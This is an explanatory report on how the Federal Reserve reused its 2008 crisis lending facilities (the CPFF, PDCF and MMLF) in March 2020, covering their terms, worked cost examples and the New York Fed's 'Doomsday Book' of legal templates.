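# How the Federal Reserve reused its 2008 crisis facilities in March 2020, and what the equivalent would be for an AI emergency

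## What were the three facilities, and what happened in March 2020?

The Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF), the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF) and the Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (MMLF) were emergency lending programmes of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve announced them on 17 and 18 March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting the markets where companies and financial firms borrow for short periods. Each revived a programme from the 2008 financial crisis. Boyarchenko, Crump and colleagues (2022), who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, say one of the main lessons of the episode is that experience makes a response faster. How much time preparation saves also matters to governments and AI developers, who may one day have hours or days to act on an AI system that is causing serious harm.

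The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington authorises programmes of this kind, and its twelve regional Reserve Banks carry them out. The New York Fed ran the CPFF and the PDCF, and the Boston Fed ran the MMLF. Staff at those two banks wrote most of the detailed accounts of the facilities, so the accounts are good evidence of how the facilities operated but less independent evidence of how well they worked.

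### The markets and the links between them

Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies and financial firms sell to fund daily needs such as payroll and inventory. It is usually unsecured, except for asset-backed commercial paper, which has a pool of assets as collateral. Boyarchenko and colleagues put the market at about $1.1 trillion in the first quarter of 2020, roughly half its 2007 peak. Most issuers roll over their paper, which means that when one note falls due, they sell another and use the proceeds to repay the holder of the old one. An issuer that cannot roll over has to find the cash elsewhere within days, even if its business is sound.

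Money market funds have historically been the largest group of buyers. They pool investors' cash and put it into high-quality short-term debt. Government funds hold almost only government securities and loans secured by them, while prime funds also buy private debt, mainly commercial paper and certificates of deposit (tradable time deposits at banks). Investors can leave a prime fund at short notice, but the paper it holds may not mature for months. The fund uses its cash to pay the first investors who leave and has to sell paper to pay later ones, so anyone who expects others to leave has a reason to go first.

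A reform meant to make prime funds safer had strengthened that incentive. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, adopted rules that let a prime fund charge a fee of up to 2 percent on withdrawals, or suspend them for up to ten business days, once its "weekly liquid assets" fell below 30 percent of the total. These are cash, government securities and other holdings that the fund can turn into cash within about a week. Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) report earlier work by two of them, which found that among domestic funds for institutional investors, a fund with ten percentage points less in weekly liquid assets at the end of 2019 had daily outflows 1.1 percentage points higher during the March 2020 run. But the fees and suspensions cannot be the whole explanation, because investors also withdrew a great deal of money that month from other short-term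 bond funds, which had neither.

Dealers stand between the issuers and the funds. A primary dealer is a securities firm that trades directly with the New York Fed and makes markets in bonds, meaning it buys when customers want to sell and holds the securities until it finds another buyer. Dealers finance much of this inventory with repurchase agreements, or repos, in which the dealer sells a security for cash and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. A repo is in effect a loan secured by the security. In tri-party repo, a clearing bank holds the security and moves the cash between borrower and lender. *The Primary Dealer Credit Facility* (Martin and McLaughlin 2022) reports that borrowers raised about $340 billion in this market against non-government securities in March 2020. Most primary dealers are not banks, so they cannot borrow from the discount window, the Federal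 Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks.

A run can spread through these links. Investors withdraw from prime funds, and the funds stop buying new commercial paper and try to sell what they hold. Issuers whose paper is maturing then have to pay much higher interest or borrow for only a few days. Sellers turn to the dealers, whose inventories grow, and the dealers need more repo funding just when cash lenders have become cautious. Some of those lenders are prime funds. The funds that later used the MMLF had about a fifth of their portfolios in repos at the end of February. A dealer that cannot finance more inventory bids less for it or stops bidding. Prices fall, which gives the investors still in the funds more reason to leave.

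The figures for March 2020 fit this account fairly well. Anadu and colleagues find that between 6 and 18 March, the gap between overnight commercial paper rates and the rate the Federal Reserve paid on bank reserves widened by 1.1 percentage points for top-rated asset-backed paper and by 1.0 for top-rated non-financial companies. The gap moved by only 0.05 points for top-rated financial firms, whereas the financial sector had been the source of the trouble in 2008. Boyarchenko and colleagues repeat an anecdotal claim that investors refused to lend for longer than about five days, but they see no fall in issuance in the data, only a decline in the total amount outstanding. On the dealers' side, Martin and McLaughlin describe many kinds of investors selling to build up cash, and repo conditions that had deteriorated sharply by mid-March.

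### From 6 March to 23 March

The outflows began on 6 March. By 26 March domestic prime funds had lost $143 billion, or 19 percent of their assets of December 2019, on the count of Anadu and colleagues. In September 2008, after the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, prime fund assets had dropped by 18 percent. A pandemic and a bank failure are very different shocks, and the two runs came out almost the same size in proportion to the industry. (The 19 percent implies a base of about $750 billion, well below the $1.2 trillion or so that all domestic prime funds held at the end of 2019. The daily flows come from a data provider that covered 82 percent of the money fund industry, which accounts for part of the gap.)

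Large investors withdrew their money fastest. Institutional prime funds lost 33 percent of their assets in those three weeks, while retail prime funds lost 10 percent. Dollar prime funds based in Europe, whose investors are almost all institutions, lost $100 billion, or 27 percent. Over the month, domestic government funds took in $827 billion, several times what had left the prime funds, so a good part of that money must have come from elsewhere. Investors were moving to safer assets generally, not just leaving prime funds.

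The Federal Reserve began with its ordinary tools, as *The COVID-19 Crisis and the Federal Reserve's Policy Response* (Clarida, Duygan-Bump and Scotti, 2021) describes. On 3 March, before the run, the rate-setting committee cut its policy rate by half a percentage point. From 9 March the Federal Reserve increased its repo lending to primary dealers, to help them carry their growing stocks of Treasury and government-backed mortgage securities. On 15 March the committee cut the policy rate by another full point, to a range of 0 to 0.25 percent, and committed to buying at least $700 billion of Treasury and mortgage securities. The same day the Federal Reserve lowered the discount window rate to 0.25 percent and offered banks loans of up to 90 days. None of these measures directly provided cash to a prime fund that needed to sell a three-month company note, or to a dealer holding a large stock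 of corporate debt.

The three revived facilities were meant to fill that gap. The Federal Reserve (2020) announced the CPFF at 10:45 a.m. on Tuesday 17 March, the PDCF at 6:00 p.m. that day (Federal Reserve, 2020) and the MMLF at 11:30 p.m. on Wednesday (Federal Reserve, 2020), less than 37 hours after the first announcement. (The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a briefing for members of Congress, dates the MMLF to 19 March, probably because it was announced so late at night.) The MMLF announcement came with a term sheet, a short public document that states who may use a facility, against what assets, at what price and until when. All three releases were outlines, and the Federal Reserve promised fuller terms later. The PDCF opened on 20 March, the MMLF on 23 March and the CPFF only on 14 April.

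At 8:00 a.m. on 23 March the Federal Reserve (2020) announced a much wider package. It dropped the limit on its purchases of Treasury and mortgage securities and said it would buy "in the amounts needed". It set up two facilities for corporate bonds, which had no predecessor in 2008, and revived another crisis-era programme for securities backed by consumer and small business loans. Together these were to provide up to $300 billion. The Fed also opened the MMLF to certificates of deposit and more kinds of municipal debt, opened the CPFF to tax-exempt paper, and lowered the CPFF's price. Because it took so many measures in so few days, it is hard to attribute any later improvement to one facility, as Anadu and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

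### How the cash moved

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Federal Reserve to lend to borrowers other than banks in "unusual and exigent" circumstances, if the Treasury Secretary approves. The Reserve Bank making the loan must hold security it considers sufficient, so each of the three facilities has some protection for the central bank against losses if a borrower fails.

**The CPFF** was for issuers that could not roll over their commercial paper. For example, a manufacturer whose top-rated paper falls due this week registers with the facility and pays an upfront fee of 10 basis points (0.1%). It then sells a new three-month note, through a commercial paper dealer, to CP Funding Facility II LLC, a company that exists only to buy such paper. The New York Fed lends the LLC the purchase money and takes all the LLC's assets as collateral. The sale settles the same day, and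 the manufacturer uses the cash to repay the investors who held its old note. The LLC holds the new note for three months, after which the manufacturer repays the LLC and the LLC repays the New York Fed.

The Federal Reserve works through a company because there are legal limits on the kinds of securities it can buy, the Congressional Research Service explains. A company under its control can buy the notes, while the Reserve Bank itself only makes a loan. If the manufacturer defaults, the company's fees and earnings absorb the loss, together with $10 billion of equity that the Treasury put in from its Exchange Stabilization Fund. The New York Fed loses money only if the losses exceed those funds. Private investors were supposed to benefit without selling anything to the facility. Someone who buys a three-month note from the manufacturer worries less about repayment if the manufacturer can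 always raise the money from the CPFF, and so should be more willing to lend for three months again. The facility was modeled on the CPFF of October 2008.

**The PDCF** lent to dealers. A dealer holding corporate bonds that it could neither sell nor finance on normal terms could deliver them to the clearing bank in the tri-party repo market, which held them for the New York Fed and credited the dealer with the New York Fed's cash. The loan could run overnight or for up to 90 days, at the rate banks paid at the discount window. When it ended, the dealer returned the cash with interest and took back its bonds. The facility accepted a broad range of investment-grade debt, including commercial paper. It also accepted shares, which the discount window does not.

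The New York Fed limits its risk by lending less than the collateral is worth, a practice called applying a margin. It also lends with recourse, so if the dealer fails and the bonds sell for less than the debt, it can claim the firm's other assets. The dealer's owners and other creditors therefore take losses before the central bank does. Martin and McLaughlin contrast this with the nonrecourse facilities, for which the Treasury supplied capital to absorb the first losses. The Federal Reserve modeled the facility on the PDCF it created in March 2008, after Bear Stearns, a large securities firm, nearly went bankrupt.

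**The MMLF** supported money market funds by lending to banks so that they could buy the funds' assets. Lending directly to a prime fund would have increased its leverage. Any loss on the portfolio would then have weighed more heavily on the investors who stayed, giving them another reason to run. The Federal Reserve had faced this problem in September 2008 and created the Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (AMLF), which also lent to banks to buy assets from the funds. The MMLF was modelled on the AMLF, and the Federal Reserve described their structures as "very similar" in its announcement of 18 March.

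### $100 million through the MMLF

Suppose a prime fund bought commercial paper in February at a yield of 1.60 percent. In late March the paper has 90 days left to run, and the fund carries it at an amortised cost of $100 million, which is the price it paid plus the interest earned so far. Investors are leaving and the fund needs cash. Buyers now want a yield of, say, 3.60 percent, which would put the paper's price at about $99.5 million. Selling at that price would cost the remaining investors about half a million dollars.

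The MMLF gives the fund a better exit. The Federal Reserve's own answers to frequently asked questions, which a law firm reprinted in Chapman's *Federal Reserve Posts FAQ and Borrowing Documents for Money Market Liquidity Facility* (2020), set out the steps:

1. A bank agrees to buy the paper from the fund at amortised cost, $100 million.
2. By noon on the day of the loan, the bank e-mails the Boston Fed a spreadsheet that lists the paper. By 3:30 p.m. it transfers the paper to the Boston Fed's account at the securities depository as collateral.
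3. The Boston Fed lends the bank $100 million, the full price. It takes no haircut, which is the usual deduction from the value of collateral.
4. The fund has its $100 million in cash and pays the investors who are leaving.
5. When the paper matures 90 days later, the issuer pays about $100.4 million. That morning the Boston Fed debits the bank's account for the loan and the interest on it.

The rate on loans against commercial paper was 1.25 percent, one percentage point above the discount window rate. Over 90 days, counting 360 days to the year, the bank pays $312,500 in interest and earns $400,000 on the paper. It keeps the $87,500 difference without having put any of its own money into the purchase. Regulators also let banks exclude such paper when calculating their required capital, because otherwise even a riskless purchase would have reduced how much they could lend.

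The margin could also be negative. Chapman noted that paper sold between roughly 4 and 13 March, after the first rate cut and before commercial paper rates jumped, typically yielded less than 1.25 percent. A $100 million holding at 1.05 percent would earn $262,500 over the 90 days, $50,000 less than the loan would cost. A fund could therefore hold good-quality paper and still find no bank willing to buy it with a Boston Fed loan.

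If the issuer then fails and the paper turns out to be worth $60 million, the fund loses nothing, because it has already sold the paper at book value, and its investors have their money. The bank loses the paper and the profit it had hoped for, but it owes nothing more because the loan is nonrecourse, which means that the lender can claim only the pledged asset. The Boston Fed is left with a claim worth $60 million against a loan of $100 million. The Treasury had promised it $10 billion of credit protection from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The announcement doesn't say in what order the two would bear losses, but on the ordinary meaning of credit protection, the Treasury would cover the missing $40 million. It would take 250 failures of this size to use up the $10 billion and leave the Boston Fed exposed to further losses.

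The risk that the issuer will not pay has therefore passed from the fund's investors, through the bank, to the public. That risk did not materialise in 2020. Anadu and colleagues report that borrowers repaid every MMLF loan in full and with interest, as they had every AMLF loan after 2008.

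## Which 2008 terms were copied, and which had to change?

The Federal Reserve kept the structure of all three facilities but changed many of their prices and eligible assets. The copying is easiest to see in the CPFF. The New York Fed's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2008) sets out the terms of 14 October 2008, and the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility 2020* (2020) sets out those of 17 March 2020. Most sentences in the 2020 document are copied almost word for word from the 2008 one. The drafters changed the dates and the price, and added the Treasury's $10 billion and a footnote on issuers that lose their top rating.

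Boyarchenko and colleagues write that the facility drew on "legal, trading, investment, custodial, administrative, and risk management blueprints" from 2008. They don't describe each blueprint, but the 2020 arrangements are recognisably the same. As in 2008, a company bought the paper, dealers connected it with issuers, and the New York Fed hired outside firms for the daily work. The asset manager PIMCO handled the purchases, and the bank State Street held the assets and kept the accounts.

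For the other two facilities, the 2008 terms below come mainly from comparisons by Martin and McLaughlin and by Anadu and colleagues. The MMLF's 2020 terms come from the Federal Reserve's *Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2020). The CPFF's price is a spread over the three-month overnight index swap (OIS) rate, which reflects what traders expect overnight interest rates to average over the next three months.

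| Facility | Term | 2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CPFF** | Users | US issuers of commercial paper, including those with foreign parents | The same, plus municipal issuers from 23 March |
| | Eligible assets | Top-rated unsecured and asset-backed paper | The same, plus one sale by issuers downgraded after 17 March |
| | Price | Unsecured: OIS + 100 basis points and a surcharge of 100. Asset-backed: OIS + 300. Registration fee of 10 | OIS + 200 for both, cut to 110 on 23 March. Downgraded issuers: OIS + 200. Registration fee of 10 |
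| | Maturity | Three months | Three months |
| | Vehicle | A company that borrows from the New York Fed | The same design, with a new company |
| | Loss protection | Surcharges, fees and earnings | Fees, earnings and $10 billion from the Treasury |
| **PDCF** | Users | Primary dealers | Primary dealers |
| | Eligible assets | Investment-grade securities at first, lower-rated ones as well after 14 September | Investment-grade debt and a broad range of shares |
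| | Price | A backstop rate, unattractive in normal markets | The discount window rate |
| | Maturity | Overnight | Overnight to 90 days |
| | Vehicle | None (direct loans) | None (direct loans) |
| | Loss protection | Pledged securities and a claim on the dealer's other assets | The same |
| **AMLF / MMLF** | Users | Banks that buy from prime funds | Banks that buy from prime funds and, from 20 March, tax-exempt funds |
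| | Eligible assets | Top-rated asset-backed commercial paper | Government securities and top-rated commercial paper, then municipal debt and certificates of deposit |
| | Price | The discount window rate | The discount window rate, plus 25 basis points for municipal debt and 100 for private debt |
| | Maturity | That of the pledged paper | That of the pledged asset, up to 12 months |
| | Vehicle | None (nonrecourse loans to banks) | None (nonrecourse loans to banks) |
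| | Loss protection | Pledged paper | Pledged assets and $10 billion from the Treasury |

### Which version of the CPFF the drafters copied

The term sheet of 14 October 2008 was the second version of the terms. A week earlier, the New York Fed's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2008) had outlined them without setting a price. The Federal Reserve planned to consult market participants on pricing, and the outline gave 100 basis points only as an example. The outline also capped what an issuer could sell to the facility at its average amount of paper outstanding in August 2008, minus the amount other investors still held. An issuer that had averaged $400 million and still had $300 million with other investors could therefore sell the facility $100 million.

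The second version based the cap on the largest amount the issuer had outstanding on any day between January and August. If the same issuer had peaked at $600 million, it could now sell $300 million. That week the New York Fed also set the spreads and the registration fee, and had the company buy through primary dealers instead of directly from issuers. In 2020 the Federal Reserve published the generous cap, the fee and the dealer arrangement on the first day, and only had to change the period for the cap to the year that ended on 16 March 2020.

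The 2020 drafters seem to have missed a later improvement, though. By June 2009, the terms in the New York Fed's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2009) excluded asset-backed programmes that had been inactive before the facility existed. A programme counted as inactive if it had sold paper only to its own sponsor for three months or longer in the first eight months of 2008. This rule was presumably meant to stop sponsors from reviving dormant programmes just to get cheap central bank money. The term sheet of 17 March 2020 lacks it. Chapman's *Federal Reserve Amends Pricing, Adds Municipal Issuers, and Makes Other Changes* (2020) covers the 23 March revision, which restored the rule with new dates and almost the same wording. The 17 March text is closer to the October 2008 version than to the 2009 one, which suggests that the drafters started from the older version, though they may have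 left the rule out on purpose at first.

### One price for secured and unsecured paper

In 2008 an asset-backed programme paid 100 basis points more than an issuer of unsecured paper. The Federal Reserve dropped that difference in 2020, and changes in the market justified the decision. Boyarchenko and colleagues describe a sharp fall in asset-backed issuance after the 2008 crisis. Most of that paper had financed banks and other financial firms, so the financial sector's share of the market also shrank, although the share of foreign financial institutions grew. American non-financial companies borrowed more, and they were the main worry in March 2020.

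Relative prices had also changed. On 16 September 2008, the spread on overnight top-rated asset-backed paper jumped to 3.6 percentage points, Anadu and colleagues report, while the spikes for top-rated unsecured paper were smaller. In March 2020, the spreads on asset-backed and non-financial paper widened by nearly the same amount. These are overnight rates and the facility bought three-month paper, so the comparison is rough, but a premium of 100 basis points for asset-backed paper would have been hard to justify with these figures. The Federal Reserve also had a policy reason to keep this paper affordable. In its report to Congress on the CPFF, it described asset-backed programmes as an important source of funding for smaller businesses, which can sell their receivables (unpaid customer invoices) to a programme when they cannot reach the capital markets directly (Federal Reserve, 2020).

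Boyarchenko and colleagues say the first 2020 price, 200 basis points, equalled the full 2008 price. That is true for unsecured paper, whose 2008 spread and surcharge totalled 200 basis points. But asset-backed programmes had paid 300 basis points in 2008, so their price fell by 100 on the first day.

### Treasury equity and the old surcharge

The 2008 surcharge was a form of insurance, because issuers who paid it were in effect building a common reserve against one another's defaults. Under the first outline, an issuer of unsecured paper had to secure it to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction with collateral, a guarantee or an upfront fee. A week later the fee had become a surcharge of 100 basis points a year, payable at each sale, which an issuer could still avoid by providing acceptable collateral or a guarantee.

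In 2020 the Treasury supplied a $10 billion reserve against credit losses in the CPFF, under a law that had changed since 2008. The original CPFF had no formal credit protection like this. Boyarchenko and colleagues explain that officials based the amount on the highest one-year rate at which top-rated issuers had ever lost their prime rating. They also report that no top-rated commercial paper had ever defaulted, which made this a cautious basis. The term sheet of 17 March describes the $10 billion only as "credit protection" for the New York Fed. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2020), the July edition, describes it as an equity investment in the company that buys the paper.

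The Treasury's money removed much of the need for the surcharge. But the first 2020 price still included an equivalent charge, because the drafters carried over the 2008 total for unsecured paper. Six days later, the Federal Reserve cut the spread to 110 basis points.

### What $100 million cost an issuer

Suppose a manufacturer sells the facility $100 million of three-month paper. At a spread of 200 basis points, it pays 2 percent of $100 million for a quarter of a year, or about $500,000 over the OIS rate. The cut to 110 basis points reduces this to about $275,000, saving the manufacturer $225,000 on each such sale. In 2008 the same sale would also have cost $500,000, half of it as the surcharge, and an asset-backed programme would have paid $750,000.

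An issuer also pays a one-time registration fee of 10 basis points on the largest amount it is allowed to sell, however much it actually sells. A manufacturer whose paper peaked at $100 million over the previous year pays $100,000, which brings the cost of its first sale to $600,000 at the original price or $375,000 at the lower one. A company whose paper peaked at $500 million but now needs to sell only $100 million pays a fee of $500,000, nearly twice what it pays for the spread at 110 basis points.

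Boyarchenko and colleagues report that some market participants objected more to the fee in 2020 than in 2008, even though its structure was the same. The spread had fallen, so the fee made up a larger part of the total cost, which may help explain the stronger objections.

The New York Fed paper attributes the cut to consistency with the other facilities and market conditions at the time. If the OIS rate was in the same range as the policy rate, 0 to 0.25 percent, the CPFF's original price of OIS plus 200 basis points was 2.00 to 2.25 percent. A bank that used the MMLF to finance commercial paper it had bought from a fund paid 1.25 percent. Issuers would therefore have paid much more to sell new paper to the CPFF than banks paid to finance old paper of the same quality. With the same OIS range, the cut to OIS plus 110 lowered the CPFF's price to 1.10 to 1.35 percent, in line with the MMLF.

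A backstop should cost less than private money in a panic and more in normal times, so that issuers leave it once markets recover. Three-month paper from top-rated non-financial companies averaged 18 basis points over OIS in 2019. By 17 March 2020, the day of the announcement, that spread had reached roughly 180. A spread of 200 was still more than a typical issuer was paying in the market that day. A spread of 110 undercut the stressed market and was still about six times the 2019 average.

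### Downgraded issuers and municipalities

The pandemic threatened some sound companies' top ratings just when they needed the facility. The Federal Reserve had never bought lower-rated paper through the CPFF, but in 2020 it made a narrow exception. A hotel chain that held the top rating on 17 March and dropped one tier in April, for example, could sell to the facility once, at OIS plus 200, up to the amount it had outstanding the day before the downgrade. It then had three months to arrange other funding. The first version of the rule had capped the sale at the amount outstanding on 17 March and left the price to be set later. A competitor already in the second tier on 17 March could sell nothing. Second-tier paper had become a larger part of the market since 2008, so the borrowers left out mattered more than they had in the earlier crisis.

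Municipal paper became eligible on 23 March. State and local governments use short-term borrowing to pay for things such as transport, housing and health care. They faced higher spending and could not predict their revenue, and investors had become much less willing to lend to them. The change gave them some support until early April, when the Federal Reserve and the Treasury announced a separate $500 billion facility for them.

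Two later changes opened the CPFF to more firms. In May 2020 the Federal Reserve began to accept ratings from three more agencies, provided that one of the original three had also given the issuer a qualifying rating. In July it opened the facility to dealers other than the primary dealers, and seven had joined by February 2021. By then few issuers needed the facility, which had made most of its purchases in its first few weeks.

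### Why the dealers' loans grew from overnight to 90 days

The 2008 PDCF lent only overnight, so a dealer that financed bonds through it had to renew the loan or find a private lender every day. In 2020 dealers could borrow for up to 90 days, the same maximum the Federal Reserve had offered banks at the discount window two days earlier.

Martin and McLaughlin link this choice to the liquidity coverage ratio, a rule that regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. It requires large banking groups, many of which own a primary dealer, to hold enough liquid assets to cover the cash they might have to pay out over 30 days of stress. An overnight loan always falls due within those 30 days, while a 90-day loan does so only in its last month, which is why the right to renew mattered as well. Martin and McLaughlin say that the loans complied with the rule because they could run beyond 30 days and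 because dealers could renew or prepay them at will. The overnight terms of 2008 would have fitted poorly with this rule, which did not exist when the Federal Reserve set them.

Dealers used the longer terms heavily. Loans of a week or more made up 96 percent of the dollars lent, and 41 percent of loans ran for about three months. Martin and McLaughlin conclude that the 2020 version was probably more effective than an overnight facility would have been. The figures show which terms dealers preferred when they had a choice, but not what they would have done if only overnight loans had been available.

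After 14 September 2008, the day before Lehman's bankruptcy, the PDCF accepted securities below investment grade, which implies that the original collateral list of March 2008 had stopped at investment grade. The 2020 facility returned to that limit for debt and also accepted shares, because dealers routinely finance them in the tri-party repo market. Its list was still much narrower than the one in force after Lehman's failure, so Martin and McLaughlin warn against comparing the 2020 facility's peak lending of about $35 billion with the 2008 peak of more than $140 billion.

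In 2008 lenders also feared that some dealers would fail because of their subprime mortgage holdings, whereas in 2020 dealers were in trouble because so many customers were selling at once. This difference may be why the Federal Reserve could lend against better collateral and for longer in 2020, though Martin and McLaughlin do not say so.

### Three versions of the money fund list

The MMLF's asset list changed more than any of its other terms, and the Federal Reserve revised it twice in five days:

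- **18 March:** Prime funds could sell Treasury securities, other securities with government backing, and top-rated commercial paper, both asset-backed and unsecured. The AMLF had accepted only the asset-backed kind.
- **20 March:** The Federal Reserve (2020) admitted tax-exempt funds, which invest in the debt of state and local governments, and added short-term municipal debt to the list.
- **23 March:** The Federal Reserve added negotiable certificates of deposit and variable rate demand notes, which are mostly long-term municipal bonds that the holder can return for cash at short notice. The Boston Fed accepted both from 25 March.

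Anadu and colleagues give average holdings at the end of February for the prime funds that later used the MMLF. Asset-backed commercial paper made up 12.5 percent of the average portfolio, which is the most a reissued AMLF could have covered. The first MMLF list covered about half, and adding certificates of deposit, another 26 percent, raised that to about three-quarters. These are upper limits, because some of the assets would have failed the facility's tests on rating, maturity or the issuer's nationality. Most of the rest was repo lending. The Federal Reserve said it might accept some of that too, but in the term sheet of November 2020 this was still only a possibility.

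The first version of the facility excluded certificates of deposit, but funds started to sell them as soon as they could. On 25 March, the facility's busiest day, banks pledged $18 billion of assets to it, and 53 percent of that day's sales were certificates of deposit. Over the facility's life, they made up 36 percent of the $58 billion that banks pledged, or about $21 billion. Asset-backed commercial paper, the only asset the 2008 facility would have accepted, made up 44 percent. Under the 2008 list, funds might have sold more asset-backed paper, but they didn't own very much of it.

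Loan pricing also became more detailed. The AMLF needed only one price, the discount window rate, because it took one kind of asset. The MMLF charged that rate on loans against government-backed securities, but added 25 basis points for municipal debt and 100 for commercial paper and certificates of deposit.

In June 2009, when markets had calmed, the Federal Reserve limited the AMLF to funds whose investors had withdrawn more than a set amount. The MMLF did not have this rule, so a fund could use it before its investors had withdrawn much money.

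### Capital relief for the banks

The fund facilities worked only if banks were willing to act as go-betweens, and bank capital rules discouraged them. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, however safe those assets are. Suppose the rule requires $5 of capital for every $100 of assets. A bank that buys $100 million of commercial paper from a fund then needs $5 million of capital, even though the nonrecourse loan has removed the bank's risk. The $87,500 the bank earned over 90 days in the earlier example would be a return on that capital of 7 percent a year before any costs, which many banks would consider too low.

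On 19 March 2020, the day after the MMLF's announcement, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators issued a rule that excluded these purchases from both the leverage ratio and the risk-based ratios, which give riskier assets more weight. The Federal Reserve had issued a similar exemption alongside the AMLF in September 2008 for the banks and holding companies it supervised, so the idea and much of the reasoning already existed.

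The liquidity coverage ratio was newer, and relief from it took almost seven weeks, compared with one day for the relief that had a precedent from 2008. Regulators did not neutralise the effect of MMLF loans on the ratio until 5 May, twelve days after the facility had made its last loan. The rule could still help banks whose loans had not yet matured, but it came too late to persuade any bank to take part. The lack of a precedent may explain the delay, but this is only one case and there may have been other causes.

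None of the amendments changed how cash moved through the facilities. Much as in 2008, a company bought commercial paper, dealers borrowed through tri-party repo, and banks served as intermediaries between the money market funds and the Boston Fed. The Federal Reserve had more trouble deciding what to accept and what to charge, and within a week it had corrected both the CPFF's price and the MMLF's asset list. In the CPFF's 2008 term sheet, it had reserved the right to adjust "pricing and eligibility requirements", and it copied that sentence into the 2020 version.

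## What legal work was ready, and what had the law changed since 2008?

Before the Federal Reserve could lend on any of these terms, its lawyers had to establish that the law allowed it. The New York Fed's legal department had been preparing for this since the early 1990s, and by 2012 its files included the contracts for the 2008 CPFF and PDCF. But Congress had rewritten Section 13(3) in 2010. The new version still allowed all three facilities, but each now needed the Treasury Secretary's approval. It also ruled out some of the other 2008 rescues.

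### The Doomsday Book

The New York Fed's *Doomsday Book* is a collection of emergency documents for the bank's lawyers. Version 4.1, dated 19 June 2006, was the last before the financial crisis. One volume holds agreements and other documents that lawyers may have to complete quickly, and the other holds legal memoranda. The introduction describes the collection as "intended to save time, when time is a very scarce resource". The lawyers also kept copies on CD-ROM in case the power or the network failed, though they noted that the book "assumes working computers and printers".

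If a securities firm that had never borrowed from the New York Fed needed a loan by the evening, a lawyer would start with the template loan agreement under Section 13(3) and strike out the protections that didn't apply. Federal Reserve lawyers first drafted the template in 1988 and rewrote it in 1996, 1999 and 2001. By 2006 there was a short form, with a memo explaining it, and an older long form with extra clauses that lawyers could copy. Both forms protect the lender more strongly than the standard agreement that banks sign to use the discount window, because the borrower may be unfamiliar to the Fed and because ordinary bankruptcy law is harsher on secured lenders than bank insolvency law is.

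The lawyer would also find documents for authorizing the loan: a draft request for permission to lend, a resolution for the Board of Governors to adopt, and another for the Reserve Bank's own directors. The request came from the Kansas City Fed, and the editor recommended it only as a drafting aid. Other documents included a 1990 memo on lending to securities dealers, a model guarantee for the firm's parent company to sign, and an agreement for opening an account. Without an electronic connection to the firm, the New York Fed could probably process only 20 to 30 outgoing payments a day from the account.

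The most important memoranda are the "powers opinions", which cover whether a Reserve Bank may legally take a given step. They don't cover whether the bank should take that step, and mostly don't cover how. Lawyers wrote them partly to create a record that the bank takes care to stay within its powers, even in an emergency. Other memoranda deal with collateral, payments, bankruptcy and the failure of foreign banks.

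The last item is a set of scenario sheets from late 1999, when the New York Fed was preparing for computer failures at the turn of the millennium (Y2K). That project had produced a "playbook" of general advice. The book's editor decided not to write one because each crisis is different and the agreements would probably need changes every time. In a wider sense, a playbook is all the terms, legal work, procedures and trained people that an institution has ready for a crisis, and the book covers only the legal part.

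### How the lawyers kept it current

The editor asked readers not to treat any memo as current law unless it said so, especially one written before 1992. Congress had removed long-standing limits on Section 13(3) collateral in 1991, so older memos were likely to be wrong about what collateral the Federal Reserve could accept. The editor also listed other changes in the law and noted gaps, such as limited guidance on the risk that a bankruptcy court would undo a payment to the lender.

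Every version had a number, so lawyers could check a CD-ROM against the complete paper copy. One editor approved all additions and deletions, and the revision history usually records the reason for a deletion. In April 1999 the editor removed a 1991 memo on lending to bankrupt companies, reasoning that such a loan was implausible and that any competent lawyer could give the same advice "off the cuff". The memo was back by May 2004. The editor also once discovered that a document listed in the previous version had never been in it.

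In 2004 the book's editor dropped an agreement for "back-to-back" lending, a deletion that turned out to matter in 2008. In back-to-back lending, a Reserve Bank lends to a bank so that the bank can lend to another firm. This relied on the Federal Reserve's ordinary authority to lend to banks, so it avoided the rule that five governors must vote for a Section 13(3) loan. The editor saw less need for the agreement after Congress relaxed that rule in 2001, allowing the available governors to act unanimously when fewer than five could take part.

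The editor also noted a flaw in the old draft. The Reserve Bank could claim only the collateral, so if the collateral lost value, the bank in the middle would want to hand it over instead of repaying the loan. It could do that only by defaulting, and a default on one loan often allows a bank's other lenders to demand repayment too. The editor suggested giving that bank an option to sell the collateral to the Reserve Bank in exchange for cancelling the debt.

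On 14 March 2008 the New York Fed made a loan of this kind to JPMorgan Chase, which passed the money on to Bear Stearns. In his memoir, Timothy Geithner, then the New York Fed's president, credits the idea to his general counsel, Thomas Baxter, "taking a page from the Doomsday Book" (quoted in Kuvvet 2024, *What Is in the Federal Reserve’s Doomsday Book?*). The template had been gone for almost four years, but memos on the underlying legal powers were still there, and the new contract included such an option to sell. Experienced lawyers might have found this solution anyway, but the note on why the old agreement failed was probably more useful than the agreement itself.

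The lawyers also mistakenly called JPMorgan Chase the lender in one paragraph of that contract. They corrected the error in the copy they kept for future users.

### What the lawyers added after the crisis

The New York Fed issued version 5.0 in May 2012, with a new volume for the agreements of 2008 and 2009. The new volume has folders for the CPFF and the PDCF but none for the AMLF, the 2008 money fund facility, because the Boston Fed had prepared that facility's documents. Lawyers in New York therefore had the contracts for two of the three facilities that the Federal Reserve would revive in 2020, and the third set was presumably in Boston.

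The PDCF was legally simple to reissue. The clearing banks' contracts already governed the relations between lender, dealer and clearing bank, while the New York Fed's documents set the fees, eligible collateral and margins. To change the terms, the lawyers would mainly have had to revise the New York Fed's documents. They also had a Board staff opinion on the legal authority for the facility. It was dated 2 April 2008, after the Board had authorised the original PDCF on 16 March, but in 2020 the lawyers could read it before they started.

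Version 5.0 adds a legal reason for the CPFF's 2008 surcharge on unsecured paper. The Board's lawyers believed that Section 13(3) required the surcharge because a Reserve Bank must hold sufficient security. Issuers could provide collateral or a guarantee instead of paying it, which is consistent with that reading. The New York Fed's lawyers took no position.

### What the evidence leaves open

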